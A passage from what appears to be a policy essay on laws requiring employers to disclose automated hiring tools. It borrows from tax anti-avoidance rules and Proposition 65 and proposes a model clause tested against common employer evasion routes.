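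Tax law also offers a sensible way to treat honest doubt about whether a rule applies. Since 2024 Canada has charged a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, but has exempted taxpayers who disclosed the transaction. In the United States, the penalty for a transaction with no economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed it and 40% otherwise. Similarly, a firm that tells the regulator what its software does and argues that the law doesn't apply could pay a smaller penalty than a firm that hides what its software does.

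California's privacy statute, the basis for the state's rules on automated decisions, already has a small anti-avoidance clause. It requires courts to disregard intermediate steps in a transaction that a firm designed to avoid the statute. The clause might cover a ranking tool that a vendor has split into two modules, but it fits less well where a firm has only added a reviewer or renamed the tool.

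### Random inspections and private lawsuits

None of these rules will deter a firm that expects no one to check. In the Danish experiment, both past audits and letters threatening an audit led people to report more of the income that only they knew about. Random audits also reach employers that have disclosed nothing, a group New York City's inspectors largely missed. The Platform Work Directive requires authorities to look for platforms that misclassify workers and lets courts order platforms to produce confidential evidence.

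Regulators can impose large fines when they do act. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. The directive's rules on disclosure and human review carry the GDPR's maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But one big case against a famous company does little to worry an employer with 40 staff.

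Private lawsuits can reach more firms, but the damages are sometimes far too large. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's highest court held that each scan could be a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe as many as 9,500 employees more than $17 billion for scanning their fingerprints at work. Illinois amended the law the next year so that each person can recover only once. That limit would also suit disclosure laws, because a missing notice usually harms each applicant only slightly.

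### Proposition 65 and unread warnings

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, combines a wide trigger for disclosure with private lawsuits. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 listed chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. No warning is required if the exposure is small enough, but the business must prove this. Private citizens can sue for penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation and keep a quarter of any penalty.

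A warning sign is much cheaper than a laboratory test or a lawsuit, so businesses post them widely, including in hotels and parking garages. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the following year.

Hiring notices could become less informative if employers post them just to be safe. Suppose 30% of employers rank applicants by machine and all of them post a notice. If no other employer posts one, every notice is true. If half of the other employers also post one, only 46% of notices are true. A law can prevent this by prohibiting notices about software that the employer doesn't use and by banning the phrase "may use".

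Warnings that the public ignores can still change what firms do. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley interviewed business leaders about Proposition 65, and most said that it had led them to reformulate products. Local Law 144 may have had a similar effect on the employer that reported dropping its hiring tools in New York City. A rule with a narrower trigger would require fewer warnings and would probably still have this benefit.

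### A model clause

The following clause for hiring combines these techniques. The figures in it are illustrative.

1. Before deciding, an employer must tell a person if software scores, ranks, filters out, selects or describes them as a candidate. This applies whatever the software is called, whatever its supplier intended, and whether or not the person has applied.
2. An employer that turns down or passes over a person must, on request, give specific reasons within 30 days and explain what part software played. The law presumes that software covered by paragraph 1 played a part, unless records made at the time show that someone with authority to decide had already reached the same conclusion.
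3. Paragraph 1 does not cover software that only adds up marks from people who read the application, or checks a requirement that the job advertisement states. The employer must prove that an exception applies.
4. An employer that considers more than 150 people a year must keep records of what its software produced and what its reviewers saw, did and decided. It must also file a signed yearly statement of how it used software, even if it used none.
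5. A change that makes no real difference to how an employer assesses people does not end a duty.
6. An employer must not give notice of software that it does not use.
7. The regulator must inspect a random sample of employers each year. A person who did not receive a notice or reasons may recover $500, once. An employer whose yearly statement accurately described its practice owes nothing for a reasonable mistake about the law, but must correct it.

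A small employer mostly has to post an accurate sentence and answer the people who ask. But the employer with 1,000 applications would spend about five hours giving reasons if a tenth of the 995 people it rejected asked for them and each answer took three minutes, compared with 83 hours to read every application properly.

### The clause and the résumé example

The next table applies the clause to the employer that receives 1,000 applications for five openings.

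| Escape route | What the employer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not AI | Replaces the regression with a checklist in a spreadsheet | Notice owed, because the spreadsheet scores people and nobody read the applications first |
| Not AI | Has a language model summarize each application | Notice owed, because the model describes people |
| Only assists | Gives the score 49% of the weight | Notice owed, because weight is irrelevant |
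| Nominal review | Has the recruiter approve each result after 15 seconds | Notice owed, and the presumption stands because she saw the result first |
| Low risk | Splits the tool into one module that extracts facts and another that sorts | Notice owed, because the sorting module ranks people |
| Unintended use | Pastes résumés into a chatbot whose terms forbid it | Notice owed, because the supplier's intention is irrelevant |
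| No applicants yet | Searches 1,000 résumés on file and invites 50 people | Notice owed to all 1,000 |
| Silence | Says nothing | Breach, if anyone finds out |

The clause does not apply to a hospital that checks for a nursing license stated in its advertisement, or to an employer whose spreadsheet averages three interviewers' marks. It does cover some trivial cases. A café owner who searches twelve emailed résumés for the word "barista" has filtered them with software, so she must give notice unless the advertisement asked for barista experience. A threshold for paragraph 1 would exempt her, but also small employers that let a chatbot choose whom to interview.

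Some evasion would still be possible. A recruiter could mark all 1,000 applications "reject" at one second each, then look at the scores and change the top 50 to "interview". For the other 950, the records would show that she reached the same conclusion before she saw the score, so the employer could say that software played no part. The employer would still have to give the notice, and an inspector who saw that all 50 changes matched the software's ranking could use paragraph 5. An applicant who received only her own explanation would not see that pattern.

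A recruiter who uses a chatbot on her own phone leaves no record with her employer. The company may honestly declare that it uses no software, and a random inspection would probably miss the chatbot too. Asking recruiters directly, with protection for those who answer, might reveal more than asking the company.

The clause also can't help people who never saw the job ad. If an advertising platform's software shows the ad mainly to men under 40, the employer doesn't know who was left out and can't notify them. Only the platform could disclose how it chose who saw the ad, and requiring it to do so would take a different law.

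The exception for stated requirements leaves one other gap, which seems harmless. The employer could avoid giving notice by printing the whole checklist in its advertisement, including the points and the cut-off. Anyone could then work out their own score before applying, which is more than most disclosure laws would require the employer to tell them.
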